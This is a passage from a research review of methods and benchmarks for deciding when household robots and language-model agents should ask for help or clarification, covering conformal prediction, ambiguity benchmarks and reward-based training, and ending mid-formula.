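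The team tested S-ATLAS on 110 household missions in AI2-THOR with between 1 and 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, it produced correct plans for 94.6% of missions and requested help for 4.4% of decisions. Raising the target to 95% increased these figures to 96.6% and 8.1%. With weaker models, S-ATLAS again requested help more often. At the 90% target, it did so for 8.9% of decisions with Llama 3-8b and 25% with the older Llama 2-7b.

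Even a low rate of help requests per decision can keep a person busy when there are many robots. At 4.4%, a team of 15 robots would make about two requests every three rounds of decisions.

Wang and colleagues also compared S-ATLAS with the joint version of KnowNo, using only two robots because larger teams would have taken too long. With Llama 3-8b and a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked for help with 8% of decisions and the joint version with 30%. These rates are not quite comparable because S-ATLAS makes two decisions where the joint version makes one, but even doubling the S-ATLAS rate would give only 16%, still well below 30%. S-ATLAS also took 4 minutes to plan a mission, while the joint version took 24.

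Before asking a person for help, the robots can try choosing their actions in a different order. In one mission, a robot fetching a water bottle from a closed fridge could not decide whether to go to the bottle or the fridge. When another robot chose first, only the fridge remained in its set of plausible actions, and the robots did not need to ask for help. Changing the order resolved the uncertainty in two of the five missions where it was tried. The main tests did not use reordering, and they assumed that the robots carried out every action without error.

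### Errors in seeing and acting

Some recent work includes perception and movement in the calibration. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the map a robot builds as it explores. The robot has to reach certain places while keeping the distance required for each type of object. Its planner uses the map's uncertainty to reach a mission success rate chosen by the user, without needing a model of the sensor's errors. Accounting for this uncertainty addresses one of KnowNo's assumptions, but the robot uses it to choose a safer path instead of asking for help.

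Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, deal with the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their robot arm has a trained control policy that proposes several possible movements. A world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each movement, generates the likely outcomes. A Gemini model describes each outcome in words, for example that the robot puts a block in the back right hole, and then scores the descriptions against the instruction. The list also includes "none of the above". After a conformal cut-off, the robot has three possible responses:

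| What remains in the set | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks the person what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over and show it how |

The robot later learns from these takeovers by training a correction on top of its existing policy. The choice between asking a question and requesting a takeover matters because answering a question takes a person a few seconds, while guiding an arm takes much longer. But asking which bowl someone meant is useless if the robot already knows they want the plastic one and would drop it with every movement it can propose.

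Yuan and colleagues also calibrate for a stricter goal, in that they aim to include every suitable option in the set. If someone asks for a soda and either of two cans would do, KnowNo's set needs to contain only one of them, while theirs should contain both. The robot then asks which can the person wants instead of guessing at an unstated preference. Some of these questions will be unnecessary because the person doesn't mind.

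The calibrated method did 30% better in ambiguous situations than similar methods that did not calibrate the model. But the calibration labels only mark which described outcomes fit the instruction, so the guarantee probably still depends on how accurately the world model predicts those outcomes. If the world model predicts that the arm will place the bowl safely but the arm drops it, the robot will have chosen the right description and still failed the task.

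## How well language-model planners detect ambiguous instructions

Language models often fail to detect ambiguity in an instruction, such as when it doesn't specify which of two bowls to use. They also ask about things that any person would consider settled. To measure either failure, researchers first have to decide which instructions warrant a question, and they don't fully agree.

### Which instructions deserve a question

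The examples below come from *AmbiK*, a dataset of kitchen instructions, and from two papers on household robots, *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) and *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026).

| Problem | Kitchen example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | "Fill the food storage container with honey", when there is a glass one and a plastic one | Ask which one |
| A preference is unstated | "Add my usual sauce" | Ask, unless the robot knows the person's habits |
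| Common sense settles the matter | A request to toast bread that doesn't mention the toaster | Act |
| The robot cannot do it | A request to clean the kitchen, given to a robot that can only cook | Say so |

*AmbiK* argues that a robot should act on common sense because people leave out what they expect a listener to know. For example, a robot should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, since someone who wants them unwashed has to say so. The same applies to safety choices, such as not putting a metal bowl in the microwave, although a needless question is easier to forgive when a mistake could be dangerous.

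Whether a robot should ask is sometimes debatable. AmbiK requires a question when someone wants coffee in "a mug" and the kitchen has a ceramic one and a glass one. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, reused part of AmbiK but dropped the pairs involving interchangeable tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. The benchmark in *CIRRA* requires a question after "The kitchen recycling goes out too" because "out" does not name a room. A robot that took the recycling out would lose a point for doing what most people would want.

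### AmbiK's paired tasks

AmbiK uses 1,000 random kitchens drawn from a list of more than 750 foods and kitchen items. A Mistral language model wrote a clear task for each kitchen. ChatGPT then made each task ambiguous by changing as few words as possible, such as by turning "a ceramic mug" into "a mug", and added a clarifying question with its answer. People selected and checked the results, with over 95% agreement among the three annotators.

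This produced 1,000 pairs of tasks. In 42% of the pairs, the ambiguous version depends on the person's preferences, such as which of several suitable objects to use, and only these tasks call for a question. Common sense resolves the ambiguity in another 42.5% of the pairs, and safety considerations resolve it in the remaining 15.5%.

The team tested KnowNo and four other methods:

- **LAP** multiplies KnowNo's scores by estimates of whether the robot can carry out each option.
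- **LofreeCP** builds prediction sets without the model's probabilities, partly from how often an answer recurs when the model runs repeatedly.
- **Binary** has the model name one action and label it certain or uncertain.
- **No Help** never asks.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all several generations old by late 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which some of the combinations asked for help. A good detector would ask often in tasks that depend on preferences and rarely in the others.

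| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75 | 77 | 77 | 81 |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

In the full results, every combination of method and model asked about preference tasks at most two percentage points more often than about clear ones. Scoring only one group of tasks would be misleading, since LofreeCP with Llama 2 looks excellent on the tasks that needed a question and KnowNo with GPT-4 looks perfect on those that didn't. Overall accuracy would also be misleading, because only 420 of the 2,000 tasks call for a question and a robot that never asks makes the right decision 79% of the time.

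The exact figures call for some caution. Binary's ask rate is zero with every model, probably because the team counted a request only when a method kept more than one option, and Binary always gives one. KnowNo with GPT-4 kept more options for the ambiguous task than for the clear one in 16% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the report that it never asks. The calibration also seems to have failed. KnowNo's target was 80% success, but with GPT-4 its option sets contained only 9% of the keywords that identify the intended action in clear tasks.

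The same team found 79% success with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's own, simpler tasks, close to the original result, but the robot asked for help in 85% of them. AmbiK's tasks are harder, averaging about seven steps and 23 objects, but some of the collapse in performance may come from how the team adapted the methods.

### How CLARA sorts commands

AmbiK contains no impossible tasks. CLARA handles them by sorting commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible:

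1. A language model chooses the robot's action 15 times. Each time, the program gives it a different selection of worked examples and shuffles the list of objects in the scene.
2. The program measures how much the choices differ. If they differ by more than a threshold, the command is unclear.
3. For an unclear command, the model answers whether a robot with these skills could do the task. "No" means the command is infeasible. "Yes" means it is ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the user.
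4. The program adds the user's answer to the prompt and starts again.

For a command with one object to choose, the measure in the second step is the average distance between pairs of answers:

$$\sigma = \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert g(y_i)-g(y_j)\rVert$$

Here $H$ is the number of runs, $y_i$ is the object chosen in run $i$, and $g$ turns the object's name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings are close together. If three runs of "pick a block" give a yellow, a red and a blue block, and the distances between those names are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, the average is about 2.2, whereas three identical answers would give zero.

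Park and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of a sample of clear commands fall below it, which means the method treats roughly one in five clear commands as unclear.

CLARA was tested on about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. With InstructGPT, it put 71.0% of them in the right category, compared with 53.2% when the model was just asked to name the category. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 55.6% and 37.6%. Random guessing would get about a third right. These models are even older than most of those in the AmbiK tests, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the failures show a weakness that a better model might share.

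One cooking robot was told to "cook something delicious for me". The model's choices varied too little to reach the threshold, so the robot went ahead with bacon and bread. A model that gives the same answer every time may just have a strong default, so its consistency isn't evidence of what the person wants. CLARA also tends to ask the user about objects it hasn't seen yet, when it should look for them. That would be a serious flaw in a navigating robot, because it starts most searches without its target in view.

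In 18 handover tasks with a real robot, asking questions raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 33 percentage points and InstructGPT's by 28. However, GPT-3.5 also asked more often when the command was clear. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for InstructGPT. The sample is tiny, but choosing a model by the gain in success alone would have favoured GPT-3.5 despite its additional needless questions.

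### Questions a robot should decline to answer

In embodied question answering, a person asks about a building and the agent answers from what it has seen. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* tests whether models detect when a question has no answer. To see how common such questions are, the researchers asked 50 people to watch videos of indoor spaces and write 500 questions in total for a robot. Of these, 32.4% lacked information the robot would need.

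The resulting benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones from an existing test. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the best model for each type declined to answer, and the share that people declined.

| Problem | Example | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video doesn't show it | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
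| The robot would have to handle something | What is inside the box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There isn't one.) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 10.6% | 88.6% |

Overall, people declined 91.2% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8%. GPT-5 declined 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.0%. Models did worst when several objects fit the instruction, the case where a short question would help most.

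Telling a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to watch for unanswerable questions made it decline more often, but its overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer stayed near 60%. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, while its precision fell. Since half of the questions were answerable, these figures imply that it wrongly declined about 9% of the answerable ones before the change and 58% after. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explored the building declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions and almost all of the answerable ones.

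Larger models were not reliably better at declining unanswerable questions. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model declined 23.6% of them, the 8-billion model 33.9%, and the 32-billion model 31.3%. Letting the 32-billion model reason before answering lowered its rate to 21.7%.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59.6% to 86.5%, but the model did just as well when trained on the text alone, and a simple classifier that only weighs the words in the question reached 85.9%. The models had learned that words such as "who" tend to appear in unanswerable questions. A robot can't rely on these word cues, because whether "What is on the white cabinet?" has an answer depends on how many white cabinets there are.

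This is a flaw in the benchmark as well as the models, since its two sets of questions differ too much in wording. AmbiK's minimal pairs are a better design, although its ambiguous tasks are still about five words shorter on average, so a model could identify them by length.

### Tests with models from 2026

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* found similar behaviour in newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should query or decline. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, queried or declined 39.0% of them, and a Gemini model built for robots 16.5%. Across six models, the rate was 41.3% when the named object was missing but 2.6% when several objects fit the instruction. GPT 5.4's most common error was to pick one of the possible targets without asking.

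When the prompt presented declining as an option, GPT 5.4 Mini's rate of declining rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Models given the original prompt may therefore have produced plans because they interpreted it as an order to do so. But every instruction in the test is faulty, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The AbstainEQA results are another reason not to assume that the new prompt improved the model's judgement.

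Some of the failures are also debatable. The study marks a model wrong for proposing to search for a missing object and then act, but a mobile robot should often do this.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity in text questions but rarely ask about it. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

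Model size mattered more in the text-only benchmark from *CIRRA*, where a household robot receives a new instruction while it is busy. The robot must choose whether to combine the instruction with its current task, queue it, switch to it immediately or ask a question. When a Qwen3 model made this choice directly, it was right 43.3% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 59.2% with 8 billion and 87.5% with 32 billion. But asking is the right choice in only 21 of the 120 cases, and Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate score for those.

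### Weighing a needless question against a wrong action

Derner tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, which were current small models in November 2026. None of the studies here tests the largest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which EVOLIFE uses. Derner's system, CATWAY, penalizes every mistake, so a robot can't score well by avoiding only one kind.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
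|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These costs determine how sure the robot must be before it acts. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise ambiguous. Acting has an expected cost of $5(1-p)$ and asking costs $p$, so the robot should act when

$$p > 5(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{5}{6}$$

If the alternative is an unsafe instruction, the same calculation gives $p > 18/19$, or about 95%. Derner chose the penalties used in this calculation.

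CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having the model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, then combining the results with a formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. On a separate set of household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of direct prompt and an agent that simply wrote a plan. One of the direct prompts told the small model the penalties for its errors, but this was not enough to match CATWAY.

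CATWAY also carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. This is weak evidence on its own, because a robot that asked about every instruction would do the same. But under Derner's penalties, that robot would average about 1.02 on the household instructions, nearly four times CATWAY's average.

The comparison favours CATWAY in some respects, because the prompted models saw no labelled examples and gave one answer per decision instead of eleven, and Derner settled on the set of candidate designs after seeing test results. When Derner applied the fitted system unchanged to a factory robot and a delivery robot, it was significantly cheaper in only 9 of 18 comparisons with the three alternatives, and never significantly more expensive.

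In two of the six model set-ups, a simpler version that used only the ten classifications never acted on a clear instruction. Even when all ten say "clear", the program assigns a little probability to the other categories, in case the model is wrong. Because the penalty for acting on an unsafe instruction is 20, that small probability can be enough to give asking a lower expected penalty than acting.

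## Training language-model agents to ask

Telling a language model what a question costs has little effect on how often it asks. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested several models at costs of 1 and 3, where asking was the better choice, and at 6 and 10, where acting was better. A Qwen model asked in every episode at every cost, while a Llama model asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes, even when the cost was low. A third model, Cosmos, asked in 11% to 89% of episodes depending on the wording of the prompt, but the size of the cost made no difference.

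Training can change a model's habits more reliably than a prompt, but it needs some way to tell which questions were worth asking.

### Finding the right cup

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues introduce a task called Ask-to-Act. A person tells the agent to bring "the cup" and put it on the coffee table, but wants one particular cup. The agent explores a simulated home in Habitat and may find two red cups, a white one and two green ones. It then has to work out which one the person means, using only three forms of yes-or-no question:

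- Is it the red cup?
- Is it on the kitchen counter?
- Is it the small cup?

The order of the questions matters. Suppose an agent must identify one of four bowls, a red and a blue one on a light table and a red and a yellow one on a dark table. Asking "Is it on the light table?" rules out two bowls whatever the answer, and one question about colour then identifies the right bowl.

The policy is LLaVA-OneVision, a small vision-language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It reads the instruction, its past images and actions, and the person's answers, then writes its next action as text, either a question or one of 116 skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the sink. The skills are built into the simulator, so the agent only has to choose the right one.

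Most strings of text are not valid actions, so the program blocks any word fragment that could not lead to one. It also has to correct for the bias against longer options that KnowNo avoided by using single letters, because a question is usually longer than the name of a skill. The team therefore averages over the $m$ fragments $u_1, \dots, u_m$ of an action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$\log P(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(u_i \mid s, u_{<i})$$

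### Rewards from the simulator's hidden state

Before training, another language model, Llama 3, receives a text description of each task, including every object's location and which object the person wants. It lists the subgoals, such as picking up the right cup, and all the sequences of questions that would identify the target. The program uses these lists during training to reward the agent and answer its questions. This is possible because the agent can use only three forms of question. If the agent could word its questions freely, a language model would have to judge each new question during the 50 million steps of training.

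The reward at each step is

$$r_t = 10 \cdot \text{success} + 2.5 \cdot \text{subgoal} + \frac{1}{K} \cdot \text{useful question} - 0.05 \cdot \text{over budget} - 0.01$$

Each named term is 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is the smallest number of questions that can identify the target. If a task needs three questions, each of the first three useful ones earns 0.33 and later ones earn nothing. The normal budget is also $K$, but the agent can exceed it and lose 0.05 for each extra question.

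That penalty is very small. A question over budget reduces the reward by 0.06, including the penalty for the step, and delaying a successful finish by one step reduces it by up to another 0.1, because rewards are discounted by 1% per step. Since success earns a reward of 10, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points.

### Prompting, copying and practice

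Ramrakhya and colleagues compared this agent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and with a copy of the same small model trained on examples. "New scenes" have unfamiliar layouts or objects. "New tasks" also need more questions than the training tasks, for example because there are three or four similar objects instead of two. The question columns give the number of questions as a multiple of the minimum.

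| Agent | Success, new scenes | Questions | Success, new tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full text description and worked examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has explored, and worked examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model, trained on examples | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
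| Small model, trained with rewards | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o did best when it had a complete and correct description of the home and could reason from it about which object the person meant. Its success fell sharply when it had to explore, and again when it had to rely on images. The small model trained with rewards did much better in both cases. But GPT-4o is an old model, and EVOLIFE's results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that current models may need much less training to explore and ask.

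The other small model learned to copy examples from about 40,000 successful runs. In each run, a program explored the whole home, a language model with access to the target wrote the questions, and a planner moved the object. On new tasks, the trained agent asked fewer questions than the minimum, which may partly explain its low success rate.

The agent trained with rewards had the opposite fault of asking too many questions. The team also computed an efficiency score, which divides each success by one plus the number of missing, surplus or irrelevant questions, so a success with one surplus question scores half a point. On new tasks, this agent scored 32.4%, almost the same as the 32.2% that GPT-4o scored when given a description of what it had explored. The agent completed more tasks than GPT-4o, but its excess questions lowered its score.

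### Why rewarding subgoals was not enough

The team tried rewarding only useful actions, to see whether the agent would discover for itself that questions help. They also tried rewarding only final success.

| Method | Success, new scenes | Success, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward for subgoals, none for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Full reward, but unable to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% |
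| Random choice of cup, then perfect execution | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% |

The agent with subgoal rewards did no better than one that picks a cup at random. In new scenes it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions, more than the agent with the full reward, but it hadn't learned to ask the right ones or to use the answers. A good question leads to a reward only several steps later, and only if the agent then goes to the right cup, so this reward does little to show which question helped.

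The agent with only a success reward had an even harder problem, because it would receive no positive reward until it had found the cups, identified the right one and delivered it by chance. In the tests, it never completed a task or asked a question.

The team also trained separate agents that could ask one, two or four questions above the minimum without a penalty. Success rose with the allowance, but so did the number of questions relative to the minimum. Only relevant questions still earned a reward, so the extra success came from letting the agent make more mistakes when asking.

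### Asking the same person over many days

An Ask-to-Act agent never meets the same person twice, whereas *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a household robot that works for days at a time and remembers what happened. Each simulated day has twelve hourly steps. The robot watches a person begin an activity and tries to help with the rest without instructions.

It can be unsure about the person's intention, such as whether they are making breakfast or clearing up, or about the concrete task, such as which bowl they want. PACT treats these as separate decisions:

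1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, proposes possible intentions from the camera views, the time of day and the robot's memory. A smaller trained model filters them.
2. The robot decides whether to ask about the intention. If it asks, the person's answer replaces its guess.
3. The models propose and filter concrete tasks that fit the intention, and the robot decides whether to ask about those.
4. The robot acts and stores the result. At the end of the day, the program updates the trained parts using the day's records.

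In the main version, the robot learns to make each decision by reinforcement learning. The reward depends on whether its guess would have been good enough without asking. The penalty for asking is $c$.

| | Guess is right | Guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $1$ | $-1$ |
| Ask | $-c$ | $1-c$ |

If the robot's guess is right with probability $p$, staying silent has an expected reward of $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$. Asking has an expected reward of $-pc+(1-p)(1-c)$, or $1-p-c$. Silence is therefore the better choice when

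$$2p-1 > 1-p-c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{2-c}{3}$$

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.2, the robot should stay silent when it is more than 60% sure. If the penalty is 0.5, being 50% sure is enough. Even with no penalty, the robot needs to be only two-thirds sure, because a needless question loses the point it would have earned by correctly staying silent.

This is a low standard for anything that could cause damage. Derner's penalties in CATWAY required a robot to be five-sixths sure before acting on an instruction that might be ambiguous. To make PACT equally cautious with $c$ at 0.2, a designer would have to raise the penalty for wrongly staying silent from 1 to 5.2. This calculation covers one decision at a time, but the robot learns from whole days, so it could also learn that asking early helps later.

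PACT also has a daily cap on questions. The robot sees how many it has left when it decides whether to ask. Once it has none, the program blocks any further questions. The cost $c$ discourages needless questions, and the cap protects the person if the policy still asks too often.

### How PACT compared with simpler methods

He and colleagues compared the reinforcement-learning version with a robot that never asks, five ways of prompting the language model, and two other ways of training the decision:

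- **Supervised learning** copies labels that state whether a question was needed. It treats both kinds of mistake alike, so ideally it asks when a wrong guess is more likely than a right one. The reward above gives the same rule when $c$ is 0.5.
- **Learning to defer** uses the same labels but assigns one cost to questions and another to errors. If an error costs five times as much as a question, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%.

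The tests covered five homes and ten simulated people, and in some tests the person or the home changed from day to day. The robots that could ask generally identified intentions and tasks better than the one that never asked. The advantage was clearer when the robot saw only a video of the person's first action, with no text description, and had to help with more varied activities.

Reinforcement learning and learning to defer gave the best balance between accuracy and questions. With both methods, the robot often asked a lot at first and less once it had learned about the person. Prompting with two worked examples also gave high task accuracy but led to the most questions. Prompting without examples also led to frequent questions, but without a matching gain in accuracy. Two methods that prompted the model to reason in several steps tended to ask too rarely, so the robot had to guess. The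 supervised version varied a good deal between settings. He and colleagues plot these results without listing the scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

Some of the advantage over never asking is automatic, because the simulator tells the robot the correct intention when it asks, so even a poorly timed question can't make its guess worse. Comparing policies that all ask is therefore more informative, and in that comparison the learned policies reached high accuracy with fewer questions.

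### Learning which preferences to ask about

In Ask-to-Act, the person has one object in mind and a few questions can identify it, but someone who asks for an omelette may have a dozen preferences, and the agent doesn't know which ones exist. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this problem with eight breakfast tasks in a text-based kitchen. A language model plays 16 people with an average of 14 preferences each, such as using vegan cheese or pouring the milk before the cereal. Between five and six apply to a typical task. The agent can word its questions freely.

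The Reflection-DPO training method uses a teacher that is given the person's preferences and a student that is not. Both start as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The student attempts a task, and at each step the teacher names the action it would take instead. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the student has no information that explains the choice. The program therefore shows the student both actions and has it write a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice, such as which toppings the person likes.

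Language models will write a question even when they don't need one, so the program checks whether it helps. With $x$ for everything that has happened so far, $q$ for the question and $a^t$ for the teacher's action, it computes

$$\Delta_q = P_{\text{student}}(a^t \mid q, x) - P_{\text{student}}(a^t \mid x)$$

If the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's action than to its own, the program uses the teacher's action as the training example. Otherwise it uses the question if $\Delta_q$ passes a threshold. If $\Delta_q$ doesn't pass, the program uses the teacher's action, unless the student assigns that action a far lower probability than its own, in which case the program discards the step. The formula includes the question but not an answer to it, so it may favour questions that mention the teacher's choice.

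The student then learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen action more probable than the student's original one while keeping the model close to its starting point. The training data came from 192 runs with 12 of the people. The table shows the results for the other four.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
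| Untrained, reasons before each action | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Reflection-DPO without the added questions | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |

The version without added questions did much worse than an agent that never asks. It had learned to copy choices that depend on information it didn't have, so it was effectively guessing. Learning from a teacher that knows more than the student can therefore make the student worse, unless the training also shows the student how to get the missing information.

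It is less clear that Reflection-DPO asks better questions, because it also asks four times as many as the untrained model. Someone who used the always-asking agent for 36% of tasks and the untrained model for the rest would also face 9.5 questions per task on average, and about 40.2% of their preferences would be satisfied. Reflection-DPO satisfies 42.9%, only 2.7 percentage points more, and the standard error for Reflection-DPO's result alone is 1.6 points. For the 12 people in the training data, the same calculation gives an advantage of 2.8 points.

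Patel and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training penalises questions and that the agent asks more than it needs to. Many of the extra questions were sensible, though, because they were about preferences that other people in the test had. The agent that asked before every action wasted some of its questions on things it could check itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

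### Keeping the ability to ask while learning to move

The agents in Ask-to-Act and ADAPT choose actions by name, and the simulator carries them out. A physical robot also has to control its arm, and learning this can destroy its ability to ask. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by training a robot in two stages.

In the first stage, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters learns to hold a short conversation. If someone says "Put the fruit on the plate" and the table holds an apple, a peach and an orange, the model should ask which fruit and then restate the instruction in full. A much larger model wrote 1,150 example conversations based on photographs of the robot's table, and people checked them. The small model also learns to write markers that classify an instruction as ambiguous or clear, and tell the robot to act or to refuse because the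 object isn't there. The arm does not move while the ambiguity marker is active.

In the second stage, the team freezes this model and trains a separate network to control the arm, using 410 demonstrations by a human operator. A small adapter between the two combines the completed instruction with what the camera shows.

The team tested the robot in 20 trials on each of 11 tasks, which involved placing fruit, pouring, stacking blocks and dropping a cube through a slot. Three of the other systems received clear instructions, so they didn't have to ask.

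| System | Instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| 72-billion-parameter model for dialogue, π0 for movement | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| 72-billion-parameter model for dialogue, preset movement routines | Ambiguous | 8.6% |
| π0 | Clear | 79.1% |
| π0-FAST | Clear | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clear | 20.5% |

Ask-to-Clarify succeeded almost as often when it had to ask as when it received clear instructions. Its lead over the second system is small enough to be due to chance with 220 trials per system, but its dialogue model was 36 times smaller.

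The third system resembles an Ask-to-Act agent whose skills can fail. It located objects with a camera and then carried out a fixed movement without correcting it, so small errors in position ruined many attempts. It never got a cube through the slot, while Ask-to-Clarify did so half the time. Ask-to-Act's high success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a physical robot would do with the same questions and ordinary motor skills.

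Freezing the dialogue model was essential. When Lin and colleagues let even part of it change during the second stage, the robot could no longer resolve ambiguous instructions and failed every fruit-placing trial. With the model frozen, the robot succeeded in 93% of the trials.

However, the conversations, demonstrations and tests all used the same four types of task, and the main tests used only ambiguous instructions. These show that the robot can ask a suitable question when it needs to, but not how often it would ask a needless one. This matters because the training examples were all ambiguous too.

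### Where the training signal comes from

These systems differ most in how the training program decides that a question was right.

| System | A question counts as right if | Source of that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | It matches an example conversation | A large language model, checked by people |
| Ask-to-Act | It belongs to a sequence that identifies the target | A language model that sees the simulator's hidden state |
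| ADAPT | It makes the teacher's action more probable | A teacher that knows the person's preferences |
| PACT | The robot's own guess was wrong | The simulated person's hidden intention |
| ESearch-R1 | It leads to success at a lower cost | The result of the whole task |

Written examples are the simplest to use and worked well in Ask-to-Clarify's narrow range of tasks. But an agent that copies them doesn't learn what a question is worth. In Ask-to-Act, the agent trained this way asked too few questions when tasks needed more than its examples contained.

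Training on outcomes takes account of everything that matters, including the downsides of asking, but it works only if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes asks well. Ask-to-Act's agent learned nothing from success alone because it started with no examples of the task. Zhou and colleagues first trained ESearch-R1 on example solutions, then had it attempt the same task several times and learn from the differences between attempts. Training an agent on its best runs also can't teach it a habit that hardly any of those runs contain. *ADAPT* reports results for an earlier method, STaR-GATE, which retrains a model on the third of its own runs that satisfied the most preferences. The retrained model asked only two questions per task and satisfied 33.5% of preferences for new people, no more than the untrained model.

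A simulator with hidden information solves this problem because each question can be judged separately, but someone has to build the simulator, and the judgements have to be right. Ask-to-Act could ensure they were right by restricting the questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect rewards written by a language model to be less accurate when the agent can ask anything. *SpeakRL* (2025) nevertheless uses a language model to score the quality of open-ended questions when training agents that converse in text. The trained agents' success rate was 80% higher than the untrained model's.

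PACT's signal would be the easiest to obtain from a real person. Whenever the robot asks, the answer also shows whether its guess was right, and so whether it needed to ask. If it doesn't ask, it finds out only if the person corrects it, so it learns nothing when someone puts the wrong bowl back in the cupboard without telling it.

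## Perfect simulated helpers and fallible or absent people

Most of the agents described so far were trained and tested with a program that answers every request immediately and correctly. A robot in a home or office will rarely have such help, so its success may depend on how well it copes with people who make mistakes, are busy or have gone out.

### What a shortest-path oracle assumes

When the agent in *Just Ask* asks what to do next, the simulated helper looks up the agent's viewpoint, the navigation graph and the goal, calculates the shortest route, and returns the first move. A person might lack any of these inputs. Someone sent a photograph by the robot may not recognise the corridor, may never have visited that floor, or may have forgotten where they left the mug.

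The oracle's way of answering is just as unrealistic. The simulation pauses until the answer arrives, the answer is always right, and the helper never loses patience. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that real users make mistakes when they give step-by-step directions. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, in their study with three kinds of request, similarly assume that the assistant is always present and knows the agent's position, its goal and the best way to act.

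Two of the simulators described earlier limit what the helper knows. HANNA's helpers know only some routes, and DialNav's guide has to work out the agent's location from a description. Fewer experiments have tested helpers who are wrong, unhelpful, absent or unwilling.

### Wrong answers

Chi and colleagues made their oracle give a wrong answer with a fixed probability. They assumed that people who make mistakes usually point in roughly the right direction, so a wrong move $i$ is more likely if its direction $\theta_i$ is close to the correct direction $\theta^*$:

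$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-|\theta^* - \theta_i|}}{\sum_{j} e^{-|\theta^* - \theta_j|}}$$

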